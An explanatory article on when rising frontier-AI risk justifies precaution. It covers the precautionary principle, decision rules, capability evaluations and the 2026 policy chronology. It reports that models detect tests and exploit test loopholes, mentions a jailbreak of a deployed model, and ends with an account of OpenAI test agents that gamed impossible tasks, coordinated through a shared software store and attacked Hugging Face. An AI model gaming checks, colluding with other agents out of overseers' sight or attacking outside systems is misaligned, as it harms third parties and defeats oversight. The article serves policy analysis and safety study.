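# Precautionary measures for frontier AI: when rising risk justifies domestic safeguards or international coordination

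## What precaution means for frontier AI

Precautionary measures for frontier AI are restrictions or requirements that governments and companies place on the most capable AI models before a harm has occurred, or before anyone has proved that it will. A developer might hold a model back from release, or offer it only to vetted customers. A government might require outside audits, order a company to cut off access to a model, or agree with other governments to slow development. Because these measures all have drawbacks and are proposed while the evidence is still incomplete, most of the debate is about how much evidence should be required and what should be done once it exists.

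### Frontier AI, capability and risk

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow one might only rank search results. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the systems that developers build on them, such as a chatbot or an "agent" that operates a computer with little supervision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, but by June 2026 Anthropic was selling a stronger model to the general public. A rule written for "the frontier" therefore covers different models each year, and a model that is no longer covered is no less dangerous than when it was released.

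*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a task or function that a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The report is the second edition of a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. More than 100 experts contributed, and it makes no policy recommendations. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as limits on who has access, security against theft, or monitoring of use. A model's risk profile is the set of serious harms it could cause or enable, with the likelihood and size of each, given the safeguards in place.

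The risk profile takes safeguards into account, so capability can rise while risk stays the same. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5, the public version, as more capable than any model the company had made generally available, and warns that without safeguards people could use its skill in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Anthropic therefore added a filter that sends queries on certain topics to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On those topics the public gets roughly what the older model already offered, so the new capability adds little risk there as long as the filter works. The filter sometimes catches harmless requests; Anthropic said it triggers in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and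 Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

The filter might not hold. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the discovery minor because the demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. By 1 July both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were back, and Fable 5 had a new classifier (a program that screens for forbidden uses) that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*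 (Poireault, 2026).

That percentage measures the safeguard rather than the risk. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of slipping through, someone who tried a hundred times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors its users can suspend an account long before the hundredth try. The risk also depends on that monitoring and on how much damage one success would do.

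Risk can rise without any increase in capability, most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then run the model where nobody is watching. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer can no longer recall it. How much the risk rises depends on what else is available, so Bengio and colleagues distinguish marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that posed by existing models and other technologies. If people can already download a comparable model, releasing another adds little risk. Anthropic's reply to the jailbreak was a marginal-risk argument of this kind. Published weights also bring large benefits to researchers and to companies that could never afford to train such a model themselves, and a rule against publishing them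 would sacrifice those benefits.

### The four dangers behind the debate

Arguments for precaution mostly concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The evidence is much stronger for some of these risks than for others.

AI systems can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws first, and it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

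The concern with biological weapons is uplift, which means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with not having the model. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. It is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would still hinder a novice who had this help.

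In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

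AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous mainly because it brings other dangers forward. If models help to build their successors, capabilities could jump before anyone has designed or tested matching safeguards. The February report treated this as one of several paths that progress might take by 2030. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that by 1 December Anthropic had asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable frontier models help to improve future ones.

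### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem policymakers face because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful and hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected against a serious harm.

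Their own report illustrates the time lag. It came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025. The attack on Hugging Face does not refute its judgement on loss of control, which concerned a far more drastic kind of event. Still, a legislator who consulted the report in August, with that attack in the news, would have been reading evidence at least eight months old, which is a long time in this field. According to the report, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew over the year before its publication from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

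The case for waiting also assumes that waiting will produce the missing evidence, which it may not. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold important information. If tests become less reliable as models become more capable, a government that waits a year could know less about the newest models than it knew about the old ones.

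Acting early can do real harm too, and some of the people most worried about AI take that seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks, and that there is some chance the doubters are right. He added that regulations often backfire, especially when technology is changing quickly. He therefore favoured modest rules for now, with tougher ones only if the evidence justifies them. Stronger rules would bind his own company, which is a reason for some caution about his conclusion, but he also saw a decent chance that stronger evidence would eventually justify much more significant action.

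People disagree about what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at the request of California's governor, argue that sound policy draws on more than observed harms and can also use modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies. They also warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible, and for those, observation comes too late to help. A broader standard of evidence also makes false alarms more likely, meaning precautions against a danger that turns out not to exist.

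Both reports start from the premise that early choices tend to stick, but they reach different conclusions about timing. Bengio and colleagues see a risk in acting hastily, because a bad rule may become entrenched. Bommasani and colleagues see a reason to take care early, because technical designs also become entrenched and later policy has to work around them. Much therefore depends on how easily a government can revise its first rule. Some first rules also produce evidence. A duty to report incidents, or to let outsiders test a model, imposes a far smaller burden than a ban if the danger proves unreal, and the government learns something either way.

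### From evidence to a decision

A decision about precaution runs through six linked steps.

1. Someone gathers evidence that a risk profile has changed. It may come from evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), from studies of uplift, or from incidents.
2. A trigger connects that evidence to a duty. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, whose fulfilment sets off a stated measure. Companies usually write theirs as if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this sort in 2025.
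3. Whoever sets the trigger also chooses the timing, by deciding how far below the point of real danger to put it. A wide safety margin brings more false alarms, and a narrow one leaves less time to react.
4. A government or company applies a domestic measure, which might be as light as a disclosure rule or as heavy as a block on release.
5. Some risks call for an international measure, because a country that restrains only its own developers may lose its lead to another country and be no safer.
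6. The parties check that everyone complies, and they loosen or end the limit when conditions allow. It helps to have fixed those conditions beforehand.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows what happens when a government skips some of this. By Anthropic's account, the letter ordering it gave no specific details of the national security concern. A company in that position has to guess which safeguard would satisfy the government, and its competitors cannot tell whether their own models are next. The order was also clumsily scoped. It covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and to comply at once the company had to switch off both models for every customer. Officials handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 differently a few weeks later. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first preview to "trusted partners" so that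 the model's capabilities could be assessed, and launched it publicly on 9 July. The assessments came before the wide release, and no customer lost a service they were already using.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter that asks laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
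- November 2023: governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.
- May 2024: a second summit meets in Seoul.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models.
- February 2025: a third summit meets in Paris.
- February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report appears.
- June 2026: the US government suspends foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
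- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- 12 September 2026: the heads of four leading laboratories endorse a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported.
- Late September 2026: six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described.
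- Early October 2026: President Trump announces a federal AI task force, the subject of CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
- By 1 December 2026: Anthropic puts off the training of its next frontier model until January.
- 3 December 2026: the White House publishes the six companies' first deadlines, which, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported, give each company until 31 December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls.

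## The precautionary principle as a rule for decisions

A government that acts before the evidence is complete needs a rule for when incomplete evidence is enough. The best-known candidate, the precautionary principle, grew out of environmental policy in the 1980s. Regulators had often waited for proof of harm, as with asbestos and lung disease, until it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The most quoted wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which a United Nations conference produced in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

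That demand is modest because it rules out one excuse for delay and requires no particular action. As Turner and Hartzell noted in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), someone who takes no precautions still meets it, provided they do not give scientific uncertainty as the reason.

### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts, and Turner and Hartzell describe and build on his analysis. The damage condition names the harm that an activity might do. The knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is the response when both conditions hold, which can range from paying for research into alternatives to stopping the activity. Together, they form the rule "if an activity might cause damage as bad as D, and the evidence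 for that reaches level K, then apply remedy R."

Changing D, K or R changes the principle. Suppose D is an attack that kills thousands, K is a set of tests in which a model gave novices real help with a weapon, and R is a limit on who may use the model. Few people would object to that version. But if D is any harm at all, K is a danger that nobody has ruled out, and R is a ban on release, the principle would keep almost every AI product off the market.

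Real versions of the principle cover much of this range. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread Conference agreed on a wording that dropped Rio's limit to serious or irreversible damage and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) describes the strong version as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein described this version in order to criticize it, but the Hawaii Senate's bill *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later used nearly the same formula. It would require regulation of any "substantial possible risk", "even if the supporting evidence is speculative", and would bar anyone from deploying an AI product in the state without first submitting proof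 of its safety. The bill did not get far. *We Can and Should Do Better Next Session on AI* (Fukumoto, 2026) reported that committees had deferred all of Hawaii's bills for a broader framework on AI.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
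| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Hawaii bill, 2026 | Substantial possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculative evidence is enough | No deployment without proof of safety |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that reversing the burden of proof requires the proponent to show safety to some set standard, where previously an opponent had to show harm to some set standard. The standard need not be proof beyond all doubt. The reversal also gives developers a reason to investigate risks that they may prefer not to know about when their systems are presumed safe.

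Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, want this reversal of the burden of proof for AI, and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate against human extinction by AI. They would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible adverse effects. No developer of a frontier model could meet that standard today, so in practice it would ban frontier models from the market. The law they cite is also clearer about what states may do than about what they must do. Rulings at the World Trade Organization let a government base health measures on the view of a qualified minority of scientists. But in a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversal lacks sufficient international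 support.

### When caution forbids everything

Sunstein, a legal scholar, does not object to weak versions of the principle. He objects to the strong version because restrictions carry risks too, so it forbids action and inaction alike. Requiring long drug trials protects some patients from badly tested drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may mean more coal. Even spending money on safety can lead to deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. For example, a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. Low-end estimates are that one life is lost for every $7 million of regulatory cost, a rate at which the limit would have caused nearly thirty deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for these estimates, but his argument requires only that reasonable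 people take them seriously, because the strong version requires little more than a possible risk.

AI fits this pattern well. Suppose a stronger model would bring forward a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a rule delays both the model and the drug by six months, 5,000 people die who would have lived. The actual delay to the drug might be far shorter, since clinical trials take time regardless of the model. But someone who accepts speculative evidence as a reason to act cannot dismiss the 5,000 deaths as speculative.

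The same applies to losing a lead to a rival state. Sunstein notes that naval exercises may harm marine mammals, but cancelling them may leave the navy less prepared. If the United States stopped training frontier models and China did not, the most capable systems might end up with a government that took less care with them or used them to coerce others. That is also a possible risk to safety, so the strong version of the principle would require the United States both to halt because of what its own models might do and to continue because of what a rival's might do.

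Restricting the principle to catastrophes does not help if the mere possibility of one is still enough to trigger it. Manson called this version the "catastrophe principle", and Turner and Hartzell compare his objection to it with a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering, and critics replied that God might punish people who believe for that reason. Halting AI could likewise end in catastrophe, for instance if a better model would have helped stop a pandemic.

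Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein criticized a version that is easy to refute. Most formulations apply only to severe dangers, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and in the documented cases the possible harms of regulating and not regulating were typically unequal. The Hawaii bill makes it harder to argue that no one proposes the strong version. The point about unequal harms is sounder, but it requires someone to compare the risks of regulating and not regulating, and the strong version contains no method for doing so.

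The AI debate casts doubt on Sunstein's later claim that the weak version is trivial because everyone already complies with it. Druzin and colleagues quote the trade group Chamber of Progress, which during the fight over California's SB 1047 dismissed the feared dangers as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". They also quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued that regulation aimed at existential risk should wait until regulators know more. By contrast, Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that policymakers should address AI's future risks now even though they are hard to quantify. The weak version supports Tokson's view over a call for delay based on uncertainty alone, but it does not address McGinnis's other argument, that regulation would sacrifice large and certain benefits.

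### Planning for the worst case

One way to repair the principle is to focus on the worst case, but only in certain situations. When people know the possible outcomes of a choice but cannot assign meaningful probabilities to them, they cannot calculate which option is best on average. They can still use the maximin rule, which requires no probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

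As a general rule this is far too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, to avoid losing a single point in the bad scenario. If the good scenario had a 99% chance, the second option would be worth 14.9 on average and the first 6.99. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

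1. Nobody can know the likelihoods, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

For AI, the condition about likelihoods holds better for loss of control than for cyberattacks, because past cyberattacks provide some data. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, since someone with an incurable disease, for example, cares a great deal about what AI might add to medicine. A defender of the principle can answer that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. This is persuasive for extinction, but much less so for a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid for a week.

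Gardiner's rule also assumes that caution guarantees some minimum outcome, which a halt by one country might not do. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do much more harm than the halt. The halt might prevent a catastrophe, prove unnecessary because none was coming, or fail because a rival causes one anyway.

| | Halt prevents it | No danger existed | Rival causes it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −h | −h | −C − h |
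| Continue | −C | 0 | −C |

The worst result of halting is a catastrophe plus the losses from the halt, so plain maximin recommends continuing. Minimax regret instead compares each choice with the best choice in hindsight and picks the one with the smaller maximum shortfall. Halting can fall short by at most h, and continuing by C − h, so this rule recommends a halt whenever C is more than twice h. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used a table with the same structure, about a dying lake and a chemical that might save it, and took maximin to be the properly precautionary rule. Both rules are arguably cautious, but they can give opposite advice, and neither depends on how likely each column is.

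Under Gardiner's conditions, maximin would not apply here because neither choice guarantees an acceptable minimum. It could apply if governments also bound the rival, which would remove the third column. Even then, whether it applied would depend heavily on what counts as "credible", which Gardiner's four conditions do not define.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case: pessimism about unclear probabilities, and the view that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are clear. Better evidence about AI would weaken an argument for precaution based on the first reason, but not one based on the second.

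### Matching the remedy to the threat

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, keeps the three-part structure and adds rules for fitting the parts together. His 2014 account, as presented by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, and that any remedy must be proportional. Proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that can be consistently recommended.

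To apply the principle, a government picks a safety target and counts failure to meet it as the harm. It then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence at which the principle does not contradict itself. Suppose the target is that no AI-assisted attack or AI-driven war kills thousands of people. If the mere possibility of harm is enough to rule out an action, the principle recommends halting training, because AI might help someone build weapons for such an attack. It also forbids a halt, because a rival with unmatched AI might start such a war. The government therefore raises the standard, perhaps to require a mechanism with experimental support for its main steps. If the evidence about weapons meets that standard and the evidence about war does not, the government can halt training without contradicting the principle. The halt may still be inefficient if testing and access limits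 would meet the target at lower cost.

This deals with paralysis, provided that officials look for side effects. An official who never asks whether a halt could lead to war will find the halt consistent at any standard of evidence. Sunstein calls this oversight "system neglect" and suspects that it explains much of the principle's appeal. Officials also need a basis for choosing the safety target. Munthe, who wrote his own book on precaution, regards the ethical underpinnings as a gap in Steel's account. Two governments with the same evidence could adopt opposite policies because one aims to prevent extinction and the other any death.

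### How implausible may a catastrophe be?

Neither Gardiner nor Steel gives a fixed probability below which a government may ignore a catastrophe. Calculating expected deaths does not settle the matter either, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance when a danger has no precedent. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the first probability amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of regulation, and the second amounts to eight.

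The philosopher David Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability. In his view, a threat that will almost certainly never happen is still plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or coherence with what people already know. Some courts use similar language. For example, an international tribunal's advisory opinion on seabed mining applied a duty of precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues argue that alarm among leading AI experts is enough to justify applying the principle. Expert alarm is some evidence, but it needs to be backed by a mechanism that other people can examine. However, Turner and Hartzell observe that the more evidence the knowledge condition requires, the less useful the principle is under the uncertainty it was meant for.

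In the economist Alan Randall's formulation, if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, then a remedy more potent than R is due. The standard of evidence therefore varies with the remedy, and Randall adds that a remedy likely to generate evidence needs less evidence to justify it. No single level of implausibility removes a catastrophe from consideration. A far-fetched scenario with a coherent mechanism might justify a few weeks of testing but come nowhere near justifying a ban, while a scenario with no mechanism justifies neither.

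### Whether generative models need a different approach

Bronwyn Howell argues that the European Union's AI Act, which she traces to the precautionary principle, is poorly suited to generative models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. She makes the case in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The Act sorts applications by their expected risk and attaches duties to each class. In her view, this works for a program with one purpose, but people use a generative model for countless purposes, and even its developers cannot explain why it gives a particular answer.

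AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) argues that to manage a harm, a regulator must be able to define it, detect it and design an instrument against it, and that no regulator can define an unknown harm. The paper favors rules for specific applications. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, adds that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that insurance would deal with it more constructively than risk management.

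A precautionary rule has to cover only the harms that meet its damage condition, so it can work even though nobody can list every harm. Help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks are easy to name, and testers can look for both in the model itself before anyone has built an application. A rule for specific uses would miss them, because people planning such attacks do not seek approval. It would also miss a stolen model, or one that misbehaves inside the company that made it, as OpenAI's did in July. The EU's law covers general-purpose models as well as applications, and *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) quotes its definition of those models. Insurance suits harms that money can repair and that happen often enough for an insurer to set a price.

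The objection also applies more to risk management than to precaution, because a method that needs a probability for each harm breaks down where no one can supply the probabilities. Steel makes the same complaint about cost-benefit analysis, and precautionary rules exist partly to handle such cases. AEI's July post ends close to Steel's position. It accepts that regulators may stop a release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, if the threat is a genuine catastrophe and the probabilities are unknown. This is a precautionary rule that doesn't specify its knowledge condition. Howell's case is strongest for everyday harms like biased hiring or bad medical advice, where the damage depends largely on how the AI is used and a court can often remedy it.

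### A test in five questions

What survives of these arguments fits into five questions:

1. **How severe** is the worst harm that the evidence supports?
2. **How plausible** is it? Is there a mechanism, and has anyone observed any of its steps?
3. **How reversible** is the harm, and how reversible is the remedy?
4. **Does the remedy work** against the people or systems that would cause the harm?
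5. **What new risk does it bring**, judged by the same standard of evidence as the original danger?

The severity, plausibility and reversibility of a danger determine how strong a remedy it can justify. A remedy is still unjustified if it does not work, or if its own risks are as grave and as well supported as those of the original danger. If several remedies pass these tests, policymakers should choose the least burdensome.

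A law could forbid the release of a frontier model until outsiders have tested whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The worst harm is mass death, which is plausible because several developers could not rule out biological uplift in 2025. The case for such a law is strongest for models whose weights will be public, because nobody can recall published weights.

It is less certain that the tests work. Models have become better at recognising them, and testing before release does nothing about a model that its developer is already running internally. Mandatory testing could also delay useful products by some weeks and create false confidence in models that pass, but these risks are small compared with the harm. It therefore meets the precautionary principle, and because it also produces evidence, it would do so even on weaker evidence than exists now. It would not if the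 law demanded proof of safety, as the Hawaii bill does, because no developer could supply that proof and the delay would be indefinite.

A country could impose an open-ended halt on training more capable models. The worst harm this would guard against is human extinction, which is as severe and irreversible as a harm can be, but its plausibility is disputed. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. The survey measures opinion about a possibility and predates every current model. The July attack on Hugging Face is a more concrete sign that AI agents can do serious things nobody intended, though it fell far short of extinction.

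Even if the danger of extinction is plausible enough to warrant precautions, a unilateral, open-ended halt is not justified. It would do little to reduce the danger, because existing models would stay in use and developers in other countries would keep training new ones. It would also create risks that are at least as well supported by evidence as the danger itself. Patients would wait longer for treatments, and a rival might gain a lead that the country could not recover by lifting the halt.

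The answer depends on the terms of the halt. A halt that bound every country able to train such models, and that outsiders could verify, would work far better and would remove the risk of losing a lead, though patients would still wait. A halt of a few months in response to a specific dangerous finding would have much smaller downsides, and its value would depend partly on how much researchers could learn in that time.

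## How evidence shows that risk is rising

Evidence on whether frontier AI could plausibly cause harm comes from tests of what models can do, trials of how much they help people, measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, studies of AI speeding up AI research, and real incidents. The 2026 results give much firmer evidence about growing capability than about the likelihood of a catastrophe.

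### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so dangerous-capability evaluations use tasks that stand in for the harm. Each of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, gives the model a program with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to extract a hidden string of text, the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by July the company's models had produced the right flag at least once for 700 of the tasks. This shows a skill that an attacker needs, but not that an attack would succeed, because real targets have defenders who watch for intruders and repair flaws.

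The non-profit METR (2026) tests for a different danger: that a model could do AI research by itself. Before Mythos 5 was released in June, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model had completed in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, because it had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

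In November, METR (2026) described the next version, Mythos 5.2, as a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR again thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but stressed that it was uncertain. Anthropic supplied some of the information for this evaluation too, and could edit the summary before METR approved it. When the available tasks are too easy for a model, a capability test can show only the least the model can do, but the most it can do matters more for precaution.

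### Trials of human uplift

A capability test leaves out the person who would use the model. An uplift trial includes people, randomly assigning them to different kinds of help and comparing how well they do. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use the newest model may be more skilled to begin with.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot counted human working time, so this figure measures effort saved rather than how much sooner a project would finish.

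The study compared two models and had no unaided group, so it measures how much the newer model added to the older one. That is close to the marginal risk that matters when a company decides whether to release a model. But the task was one well-defined problem with a number to improve, so the result provides little evidence about choosing which problem to work on, and none about whether a novice could make a biological weapon. A trial of that would have to put novices in a laboratory with harmless stand-ins for a pathogen, and it could not test whether they could buy the real materials. If the novices failed, the finding would apply only to the models they had used, and better models might be released before the result was published.

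### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To measure it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and run the model on the same tasks. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may need only minutes to do so. Failing the other half would be unacceptable in most jobs, but it might not matter to an attacker who can try again after each failure.

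Before the latest update, the time horizon was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours, a full working day, in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

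The update also found weaknesses. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has an automatic check for a good research idea. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, a research group that tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

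The original tasks behind the METR graph came from software engineering, so the graph alone can't support the claim that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it to suggest this. There is also no known horizon at which a model becomes dangerous. But a longer horizon does show that models can string together more steps without help, which both a large cyberattack and an escape from human control would require. The measure is also getting harder to maintain, because it is expensive to pay experts to spend weeks on a task so that a model can attempt it. For some of its longest tasks, the update relies on estimates of how long people would take.

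### Signs that AI speeds up AI research

More code does not necessarily mean better models, even if a company's own engineers say that AI has doubled their output. Anthropic therefore gave outside researchers extensive access to internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If progress used to be one unit a year and is now two, and more than half of the extra unit comes from AI, then progress without AI's help would be below 1.5 units. At the bottom of the interval, the extra progress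 is only 0.3 units, and AI's share could be as little as 0.15.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of the pace of progress draws on Epoch's index, and the two top-ranked models on that index did not meet Epoch's own standard for real work.

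Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects advanced AI to go badly by default, notes that the assessment found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Models' weakness at judgement is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, since someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that acceleration has begun. If progress became twice as fast, safety researchers would have half as long to prepare for any given capability, even if AI research were never fully automated.

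### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 arose from OpenAI's own tests of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, spent six days on its premises, and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

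On 7 July OpenAI began a round of ExploitGym tests with tens of thousands of agents. Most of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was instructed to capture its flag through one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all could fetch software from a shared internal store.

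ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks searched for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them found it could leave messages for other agents in the software store. Within an hour of the first message, an agent had posted a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others.

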